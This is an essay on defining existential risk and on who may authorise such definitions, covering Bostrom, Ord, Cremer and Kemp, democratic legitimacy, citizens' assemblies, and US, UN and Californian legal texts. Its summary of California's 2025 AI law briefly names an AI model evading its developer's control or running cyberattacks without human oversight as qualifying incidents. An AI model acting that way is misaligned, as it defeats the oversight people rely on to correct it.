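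In these cases the definition affects priorities, but totalism isn't what excludes the smaller disasters. A definition that covered only extinction would exclude them too, whatever its users thought about the value of future people.

### Coining a term and governing with it

Anyone may define "existential risk" and see whether readers find the definition useful. If scholars needed authorisation to do this, a majority could stop them from asking unwelcome questions, which academic freedom exists partly to prevent. So Bostrom needed no one's permission to define the term in 2002, and neither did Cremer and Kemp when they proposed dividing up the field, even though two people are even less representative of humanity than a research institute.

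Cremer and Kemp anticipate the objection that people who study existential risk are scholars, not decision-makers. They answer that these scholars, especially those close to the techno-utopian approach, are "rapidly and intentionally growing in influence". This growing influence is a reason to look at what happens to a definition after someone coins it.

A definition can become standard in a field without anyone deciding that it should. Fischhoff observes that people usually follow the custom of the scientific discipline that first studied a risk, often with little discussion of alternatives. The first people to use this definition were mostly philosophers, which may help explain why it concerns the value of the future rather than, say, the number of deaths. Once a definition is standard, it can affect who gets published, hired and funded.

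In 2006 a few hundred astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and nobody outside astronomy was much worse off for not having a vote. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, and its members upheld the decision in a ballot the next year. Most of the people with the most at stake in that decision were not psychiatrists. The definition of existential risk is more like the psychiatric case if it influences policy. But the old psychiatric classification was wrong because it was a bad account of gay people, and a public vote in its favour would not have made it right. In such cases researchers owe outsiders a serious hearing and room for other definitions, but they don't obviously owe them a vote on the field's terms.

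Governments need a mandate to act on a definition of risk, because they can force people to comply. Researchers don't need one to propose a definition. In the early 1960s, Mollie Orshansky of the US Social Security Administration devised a poverty line based on the cost of a cheap diet, and in 1969 the federal government made a version of it the official measure. Orshansky didn't need a mandate to do her research. The measure got its public authority from the officials who adopted it, who answered to an elected president. Similarly, it doesn't matter much that Ord's definition came from one philosopher if a legislature has examined it and chosen to use it.

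However, legislators can authorise only what they understand. If they adopt Ord's definition with nuclear war and pandemics in mind, they haven't authorised an agency to treat a decent but permanent plateau as a catastrophe. Leaving "potential" undefined in scholarly work may confuse some readers, but hidden values do the most harm in law, because officials then decide what the term means for everyone.

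Private donors are a harder case. People who care unusually strongly about the far future will be over-represented among those who study it, just as animal lovers are over-represented in animal charities. Perhaps every moral outlook does best if its supporters can concentrate on what matters most to them. That is a good defence of how people spend their own time and money, but it doesn't cover a donor who pays for a campaign to put everybody under surveillance. The campaign's opponents can at least try to persuade the government to refuse, though they will probably have less money.

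### A shared project

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making the field more democratic. The first is that reducing the risk should be a communal project. They would rather study the future of *Homo sapiens* than that of "Earth-originating intelligent life", partly because researchers can ask living people, but not posthumans, what future they want.

A common reply is that a vote can't settle whether totalism is true, but even someone who is right about what is best can lack the right to impose it. An architect may know that your house would be better without the kitchen wall, but she needs your agreement to knock it down. Likewise, a philosopher may be right that a permanent plateau would waste nearly everything of value, and a government could still wrong its citizens by making great sacrifices on their behalf to avoid that plateau.

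The reply works better for facts, since a citizens' assembly shouldn't vote on how quickly a virus spreads. But the boundary between facts and values is not entirely clear. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), a later article by Slovic, says that worldviews and values influence scientists' opinions as well as the public's, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Few subjects are closer to those limits than the probability of an event that has never happened.

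Slovic discusses a proposal by Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, to have a small group of experienced civil servants make American risk regulation more consistent. Breyer thought the public's misunderstanding of risk led Congress to overreact. Slovic agrees that technical analysis is vital but doubts that it can resolve conflicts over values or overcome distrust. He expects that answering such conflicts mainly with more science will make them worse. He proposes instead that the public take part in assessing risks as well as in deciding what to do about them.

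### Do diverse groups judge better?

The second reason is that a diverse group may make better judgements than a group of experts. Landemore supports this with Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

For example, a group might have to choose among four plans for dealing with a pandemic, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. It starts with a random plan. Each member switches to a better plan if she can see one, and the group stops when nobody can improve on the current plan. Ana can get from plan 1 or 2 to plan 3, but doesn't see how to reach plan 4. Ben can get only from plan 3 to plan 4. Cleo can get only from plan 1 to plan 2.

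| Group | Starting from 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Ben alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Cleo alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Ana and someone who thinks exactly like her | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Ana and Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben and Cleo | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Ana is the best problem-solver, but a second Ana adds nothing because she gets stuck in the same place. Ben is a worse problem-solver than Ana when each works alone, but he helps her much more than a second Ana would.

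Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that no single person can always find the best answer, and that whenever a group's answer isn't the best, somebody in the population can improve on it. It compares a group of top performers with a random group, both drawn from a very large pool that contains many copies of each type of person. The top performers are all copies of the single best type, so they get stuck on the same answers. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every type, and a group with every type always finds the best answer.

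*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the copies and the random selection have nothing to do with diversity or ability as such. It gives counterexamples that arise without some of the theorem's arbitrary assumptions. It also derives the opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions meant to allow a fair comparison. In the example above, real experts needn't be copies of Ana. If the second expert could get from plan 3 to plan 4, two experts would do as well as Ana and Ben. Diversity also isn't enough, since Ben and Cleo in the last row think differently from each other and still do worse than Ana.

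Schmidt and Barrett also mention the Marquis de Condorcet's older jury theorem. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. If each has a 49 per cent chance, the figure falls to 26 per cent. They say that the benefits of diversity in both theorems depend on everyone being "competent enough". Laypeople may not be competent enough to work out how to improve the very long-run future. But experts may be hardly any better at it, in which case there is more reason to rely on a varied crowd.

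Even if its assumptions hold, we can't use the Hong–Page theorem to decide whose idea of potential to use. Ana, Ben and Cleo can improve on each other's answers because they all agree that plan 4 is better than plan 3. The engineer and the Benedictine monk can't do this, because they disagree about whether settling Mars is better than staying on Earth. Condorcet's theorem likewise assumes that there is a right answer and that people tend towards it. A moral realist may think there is a right answer about the value of the future, but someone who doubts that most people can recognise it will not expect a majority to find it.

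The argument is better suited to finding dangers. If researchers trained at a few universities share blind spots, people with other training may notice what they miss. Cremer and Kemp give a plausible example. Most texts on existential risk list hazards, such as asteroids and engineered viruses, whereas disaster specialists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are and whether the response could make things worse. This is a reason to hire disaster specialists, but not necessarily to consult the public.

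### Extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp's third reason is that democratic control can restrain dangerous responses. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to strengthen their own authority. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions supported a surveillance network that outlasted the emergency. The nuclear threat led the US to give the president alone the power to launch an attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that, after controlling for severity, more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions.

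If a government will do this to prevent terrorism, it may do far more to prevent extinction. Cremer and Kemp don't think most believers in the techno-utopian approach want such measures, but they fear that others could exploit the idea that an astronomically valuable future is at stake.

Cremer and Kemp's American examples are awkward for their argument, because the United States was a democracy throughout, and elected representatives voted for the Patriot Act. Elections alone evidently don't prevent the Stomp Reflex, so the protection has to come from other features of democratic government, such as publicity, independent courts and the power to repeal a bad law. They write most about the loss of openness, of which the secrecy around nuclear weapons is a good example.

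### People who have no vote

Counting people's interests isn't the same as giving them a say. A benevolent dictator could give equal weight to every subject's happiness without consulting any of them. So totalists can't show that their theory is more democratic than its critics realise just by pointing out that it counts everybody's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

A stronger objection to a vote among the living is that it leaves out everyone born later, who may have more at stake. The economist Stephen Marglin defended giving less weight to the future as democratic, because living people do so themselves. Schmidt and Barrett point out that leaving out the vast number of people who will come after us also seems undemocratic. If the 10¹⁴ or more people in Newberry's estimate all had votes, the living would have less than 0.01 per cent of the total.

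Whether future people belong in the electorate depends on what entitles anyone to a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. The all-subjected principle limits that influence to people the decision binds or coerces. Future people seem to qualify under both, but Schmidt and Barrett note that the first is hard to apply to people whose existence depends on the decision. They add that several theorists now reject both principles as a starting point and would first ask why democracy is valuable.

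Extinction is an even harder case, because totalists and people with person-affecting views disagree about whether people who would never exist if we went extinct should count as voters. So defending a totalist definition by appealing to those people's votes already assumes something close to totalism.

The case for representing the victims of a permanent tyranny is much stronger, since they will exist and the regime will coerce them. But someone alive today still has to speak for them, and if researchers who believe in a vast posthuman future appoint themselves to do it, the original problem returns. A conservationist or a Thomist could claim an equal right to speak for future people, and would ask for different things.

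### Is democracy good at preventing catastrophe?

Porter and Gibbons reverse the objection, using Rawls's own theory to argue that concern about existential risk is a reason not to treat democracy as a requirement of justice.

The representatives in Rawls's original position know general facts about politics, and Porter and Gibbons think three of these count against democracy. Voters are ignorant of many important subjects, because learning about them takes effort and one vote rarely changes anything. Voters are also irrational about politics, since being wrong does an individual little harm, while disagreeing with friends can do a lot. And politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters will notice soon. Most existential risks are distant, unlikely or complicated, so they are the kind of problem such a system will neglect.

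Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that another system would do better. They compare the choice to betting on several horse races when you know little about the runners but have just seen that one is badly injured. You have some reason to doubt that this horse will win every race. They recommend "political experimentalism", which permits at least some non-democratic systems so that people can find out what works. They claim only that the representatives have a significant reason to reject the requirement of democracy, and that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might outweigh this reason.

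An experiment is useful only if people can end it. Voters can remove a bad government at the next election, but if they give up elections, their new rulers may not want the experiment to stop. Porter and Gibbons count permanent universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so they have their own reason to worry about this.

The argument is also about how well people choose policies, not who should define the goal. A voter who knows nothing about orbital debris needs experts to tell her how likely the satellite war is, but she can still have a considered view on how much it matters and whether a peaceful life on Earth would be enough for her descendants.

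Porter and Gibbons may also disagree with Cremer and Kemp less than it seems. They use "democracy" for systems with equal and universal voting rights. They mention the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elections with lotteries because powerful interests can easily capture elected politicians. A legislature chosen by lot would be undemocratic in their sense, but its members would not seem to be an elite under Landemore's definition, because they would be picked at random.

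### High stakes

According to Schmidt and Barrett, longtermism conflicts more sharply with legitimacy (a government's right to rule) than with values such as equality or freedom. On the common theories, a government acts legitimately if citizens consent, if it makes decisions through a fair democratic procedure, or if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Most citizens haven't consented to longtermist priorities or voted for them, so many policies longtermists favour could be illegitimate.

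Some philosophers reply that high stakes change what is legitimate. Ross Mittiga argues that emergencies allow governments to use powers that would normally be illegitimate, and that climate change may be a continuing emergency. John Halstead argues that nearly all major theories of democracy imply that, when enough is at stake, we should use whatever procedure gives the best results. Schmidt and Barrett think most theorists would reject Mittiga's view, since few believe that a government can earn the right to rule just by doing enough good. They also warn that a permanent state of emergency should alarm longtermists themselves, because it could end in lasting tyranny.

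Schmidt and Barrett find further support for democracy in evidence of how governments perform. Even writers who favour authoritarian responses to climate change often admit that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. The correlation doesn't prove that democracy is the cause, since democracies also tend to be richer, but it gives longtermists little reason to look for an alternative to democracy.

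In Halstead's argument, whether the stakes are high enough to set democratic procedures aside depends on what counts as a loss. If a permanent plateau is nearly as bad as extinction, then any serious threat to humanity's expansion into space is an emergency, and by Halstead's principle the public's refusal to make sacrifices for that expansion need not be decisive. If a plateau is an acceptable future, there is no emergency and the public's refusal stands. Researchers who used the totalist measure in this argument would be deciding when other people's votes count, and that decision needs authorisation from the people who would lose their say.

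## How have public bodies defined the risk, and how could more people take part?

Several public bodies have recently written their own definitions of the risk, and elected legislators have approved some of them. The officials who wrote these definitions borrowed the field's vocabulary but didn't make the loss of humanity's potential their test. The case for wider authorisation would be stronger if governments used the field's definition.

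### The American law of 2022

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. Its definitions are now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", where "potential" just means possibility. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

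Congress kept the field's term "existential risk" but limited it to extinction. A worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow isn't an existential risk under this law, and neither is a permanent return to subsistence farming. Both would presumably be global catastrophic risks, but so would a pandemic that set the world back by twenty years. Bostrom created the category of existential risk to separate losses that humanity can recover from and losses that it can't, but the American definitions make that distinction only for extinction.

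People can apply the extinction test without agreeing on what makes a future good, though it has the narrow focus on the human species that Greaves wanted to avoid. The wording about civilisation is less neutral than it looks, because an official needs some idea of what counts as progress to say that something has "set back" civilisation. The engineer who hopes to settle Mars would say that a permanent halt in technology does so, but the Benedictine monk might not.

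Congress also defined a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". An earlier version covered threats that could significantly harm or destroy civilisation "at the global scale, or lead to human extinction". The final text refers to "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization", and mentions neither extinction nor the global scale. This definition is badly drafted. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so an attack that destroyed only the American power grid could literally be a global catastrophic and existential threat.

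Both versions give the same examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. This is close to the field's own list. If researchers influenced the law, they had more effect on its list of dangers than on what it counts as a loss.

The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and to report to Congress every ten years. They must work with senior officials from sixteen groups of offices, including the Treasury, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Anyone else takes part only if these two officials think it appropriate. Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* that both parties supported the Act and that Homeland Security has published the first assessment. Elected representatives authorised the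 work, but the Act doesn't guarantee ordinary citizens a part in it.

### The United Nations

United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres called some global risks "even existential" in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, and explained that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He wanted better definitions but added, "We cannot, however, wait for an agreement on definitions before we act."

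This sounds like Ord's plan to reach safety first and decide later what humanity's potential is, but it requires less agreement. Guterres was mainly asking governments to prepare for large emergencies of any kind, and they can stockpile vaccines without a theory of the best future. He appealed to a duty to act in ways "compatible with the dignity of human life", which is closer to Jonas's principle than to the aim of maximizing total welfare.

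Heads of state and government adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which opens by warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but doesn't define them there. It defines a "complex global shock" as an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population and affects many sectors at once. The definition has no minimum number of deaths and applies whether or not the damage is permanent. An armed conflict doesn't qualify by itself.

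Guterres had proposed an Emergency Platform that would start automatically in a large enough crisis, but in the Pact, governments asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities". Whatever their reasons, talk of existential risk didn't persuade them to grant emergency powers in advance.

The Pact also promises to help children and young people "reach their full potential", meaning the potential of particular people. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, annexed to the Pact, refers to safeguarding future generations' "needs and interests". A totalist can support both aims, but neither implies that the world would be better with more people in it.

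The leaders describe themselves as "representing the peoples of the world", although many of them govern people who can't vote them out. Some states were also unhappy with the process, and the United Nations record of the meeting shows that one delegate complained that the coordinators of the negotiations had "unilaterally decided" what to include. So an official text can raise some of the same doubts about authorisation as a philosopher's book.

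Guterres's wish for better definitions is still largely unmet. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) states that the UN has no definition of global risks, and adopts a working one: an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". The report surveyed 1,111 people from governments, businesses, civil society, universities and the UN itself about 28 risks, and ranked the risks by combining how likely and how severe respondents thought each would be.

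Respondents ranked inaction on climate change as the most important risk, large-scale pollution second and "space-based events" last. The pollution category includes debris in space, and the space category includes damage to satellites, so the satellite war, which leaves humanity living decently but confined to Earth, could fall under either the second-ranked risk or the last. Respondents rated the severity of events that occur by 2050, so the survey shows little about how much they would mind being confined to Earth forever. They also weren't a sample of the general public, and 46 per cent of them came from Europe and North America.

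### Counting deaths and dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

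With a legal definition based on injuries and dollars, courts have something they can count and developers know roughly what to look for. But the definition puts an accident with 51 deaths in the same class as the end of humanity, while a ruler who gradually used AI to make himself impossible to remove might never cause an incident that qualified. The definition is a sensible compromise for a law about what companies must disclose, but it is unsuitable for ranking possible futures.

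| Text | Term | What counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Existential risk | Human extinction | Permanent tyranny or collapse |
| U.S. Code | Global catastrophic risk | Serious harm or a setback to civilisation worldwide | Any test of permanence |
| *Our Common Agenda* | Existential risk | No formal definition, but extinction is the example | Other permanent losses |
| *Pact for the Future* | Complex global shock | Severe disruption in many countries and sectors | Any test of permanence or number of deaths |
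| California's 2025 Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Gradual harm and any test of permanence |

These texts are weak evidence that the field's definition already guides governments. None of the definitions in the table distinguishes a tyranny that lasts forever from one that ends after thirty years, a distinction legislators lose by avoiding the field's definition.

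### Does a descriptive definition reduce disagreement?

People can identify extinction, injuries and property damage without first agreeing on values. Greaves nevertheless saw no clear advantage in defining the risk in these terms, because doing so would move the disagreement from which events qualify to how bad they are.

Suppose a totalist and a follower of Benatar are discussing a virus that painlessly makes everyone infertile. If "existential catastrophe" means human extinction, they agree that the virus would cause one but disagree about whether that would be bad. If it means an enormous loss of value, they disagree about whether the virus would cause one, though both think existential catastrophes are terrible.

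Neither definition helps these two much, but the choice between them matters to an epidemiologist who has to estimate how far the virus would spread. He can answer a question about infertility and extinction, but not one about value. The disagreement returns when a legislature decides how much to spend. Greaves suggests keeping the general concept evaluative and using it to pick out particular events, which scientists can then study in more neutral terms.

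Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate extinction ethics, existential ethics, catastrophic risks and extinction risks would organise research in a similar way. A permanent halt in technological progress is a good test case, because Ord counts renouncing further progress as a possible dystopia and many people wouldn't.

### A permanent halt in technology

Suppose every government banned new technology forever but let people keep what they have. Someone who studies extinction risks would ask whether the ban made humanity more or less likely to die out. Cremer and Kemp report Ord's claim that it would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". They reply that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that humanity couldn't protect itself with present technology and better use of its resources.

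Both sides may be right, over different periods. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess that the risk of natural extinction is between 0 and 0.05 per cent a century. The table compares the upper figure with Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century. It assumes, unrealistically, that each risk stays constant.

| Period | Chance of surviving natural risks of 0.05% a century | Chance of avoiding catastrophe at one in six a century |
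|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.5% | 16% |
| 100,000 years | 61% | Almost none |
| 1 million years | 0.7% | Almost none |

So a halt could eventually lead to extinction and still make the next thousand years much safer. It wouldn't remove existing nuclear weapons, so the middle column is too optimistic. Cremer and Kemp also see no reason why people couldn't keep developing defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes while giving up more dangerous inventions.

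A specialist in catastrophic risks would ask how a ban on invention would affect disasters that most people survive, and whether governments could enforce the ban. It might prevent engineered pandemics, but doctors would have no new antibiotics when bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Bostrom has conjectured that humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development stops, but Cremer and Kemp think the field is too quick to treat dangerous technology as inevitable. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. This shows that states can sometimes give up a technology, though ending all invention would be far harder than giving up one weapon.

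Extinction ethicists would ask how much it matters if the halt causes humanity to die out after 100,000 years instead of a billion. Most totalists think it matters enormously, while a contractualist would ask what the last generation would suffer.

The remaining question, in existential ethics, is whether a society that has stopped inventing can be a good one. Bostrom has written that by giving up technological development we would lose so much that it would be a catastrophe "in its own right". The monk could reply that people would still have everything they need to live well. Both might change their minds if enforcing the ban required police to raid every workshop.

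Cremer and Kemp advise researchers to separate what counts as a threat under a wide range of values from what counts as a threat only under one notion of potential. A report on the halt to progress that followed this advice could say that leaving people defenceless against an asteroid is bad on almost any view, but that the end of progress itself is bad only if much of the future's value depends on new technology. Transhumanists, most totalists and people who prize scientific knowledge believe that it does, for different reasons, so the report would be more accurate if it named these groups instead of referring to one notion of potential.

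The labels affect which policies seem available. Cremer and Kemp describe a dilemma for anyone who counts halting technological development as an existential catastrophe. Either humanity develops technology so dangerous that only universal surveillance can contain it, or it stops and suffers a catastrophe by definition. Someone who labels the two kinds of loss separately can at least ask whether the benefits of stopping some research outweigh the drawbacks.

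The four subjects overlap, as Cremer and Kemp accept. Nobody can estimate the danger of a worldwide ban without considering how governments would enforce it, and enforcement raises questions about what sort of society is acceptable. Cremer and Kemp don't say who should decide which values belong in the "wide range". If a few moral philosophers decided, they would probably choose the theories they already teach.

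### Keeping several definitions

One answer is to bring more kinds of people into the field and stop looking for a single definition, as *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) proposes. The statement came out of a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held in May 2023, and it has eighteen signatories.

The signatories list four conceptions of existential risk used in the field, without choosing between them. Some people mean extinction, societal collapse and related events. Others mean the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and others the loss of a large amount of expected value. A fourth group, following Mitchell and Chaudhury, treats the risk as inseparable from threats to individuals, communities and particular "worlds", so the field would also cover the destruction of a single people.

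The signatories argue that evidence about unprecedented disasters is too sparse to justify relying on a single approach, and that people who disagree can find ideas that none of them would have had alone. Broad coalitions also have more political power. The signatories hope for "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people support the same action without settling their deeper differences. For example, a totalist and the monk could both sign a ban on engineered pathogens. None of the signatories claims to know which ethical theory is right.

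They want more anthropologists, archaeologists and political scientists in the field, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They also want to spread the power to support different approaches across the community instead of leaving it to a few funders. They admit that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities.

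Futerman and colleagues posted the statement on an online forum, where some readers were sceptical. One asked for a list of which views deserved more attention and which didn't. Another thought appeals to diversity usually favour left-wing causes, and doubted that the signatories wanted more supporters of Donald Trump. A more sympathetic commenter warned that some unorthodox groups are much better than others at making themselves heard, and can crowd out the rest.

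Scholars can use four definitions of the risk in four papers, as long as they state which one each paper uses, but a government agency writing a budget can't follow all four. The signatories are also a narrow group, as they partly acknowledge. Seven of the eighteen gave Oxford or Cambridge as their affiliation. A more varied group of researchers might notice more dangers, but the public still wouldn't have chosen them.

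### A citizens' assembly for the world

Cremer and Kemp go further, wanting policy recommendations to pass through deliberative assemblies and then go to a wider pool of ordinary citizens for approval. They offer few details, but point to national climate assemblies that have recommended wide-ranging policies, including laws against the mass destruction of ecosystems.

The Global Assembly of 2021 attempted something similar for the whole world. Its organisers used a lottery based on population density to pick 100 places. Local organisations recruited candidates there, and a second lottery selected 100 people who roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education, region and attitudes to climate change. Members met online for about 68 hours between October and December, with help from interpreters and local hosts. They had to say how humanity could address the climate and ecological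 crisis in a fair and effective way. Their representatives presented the resulting declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments were not obliged to act on the declaration, which called for them, among other things, to enforce the Paris Agreement and make ecocide a crime.

Nearly all the participants in the surveys about extinction came from Britain and the United States. In an assembly like this with 100 members, chosen in proportion to population, only about five would come from those two countries. Members also have time to question experts and each other.

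A lottery is less good at including small groups. In a purely random draw of 100 people, a group that makes up 1 per cent of humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of getting no seat. The Potawatomi, who are far fewer, would almost never get a seat. To hear from people whose ancestors already lived through the end of their world, the organisers will have to invite them as witnesses or reserve places for them.

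The Global Assembly's task was also easier than deliberating about the far future. Climate change was already harming people, scientists agreed on its main causes, and the question presupposed that humanity should respond. If organisers of an assembly on the far future asked "How can humanity fulfil its potential?", they would be assuming what is in dispute. They could instead describe a permanent tyranny, a halt in technological progress and a decent life confined to Earth, without calling any of them a catastrophe, and ask members what would be lost in each.

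The choice of advisers would matter more too, because few people study these questions and many of them already have a view. Organisers could give the same cases to two assemblies with different advisers. If both condemned the tyranny but they disagreed about the halt, the verdict on the tyranny would deserve much more trust. Organisers should also publish the votes. If a legislature learned that 55 assembly members would accept the halt and 45 would not, it could act against the tyranny and leave the halt to ordinary politics.

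Unless someone is about to make an irreversible decision, nobody needs to know this decade whether people should stay on Earth, so no single assembly would have to settle the matter. American officials already have to report on catastrophic risk every ten years, and a new assembly could consider the same cases each time.
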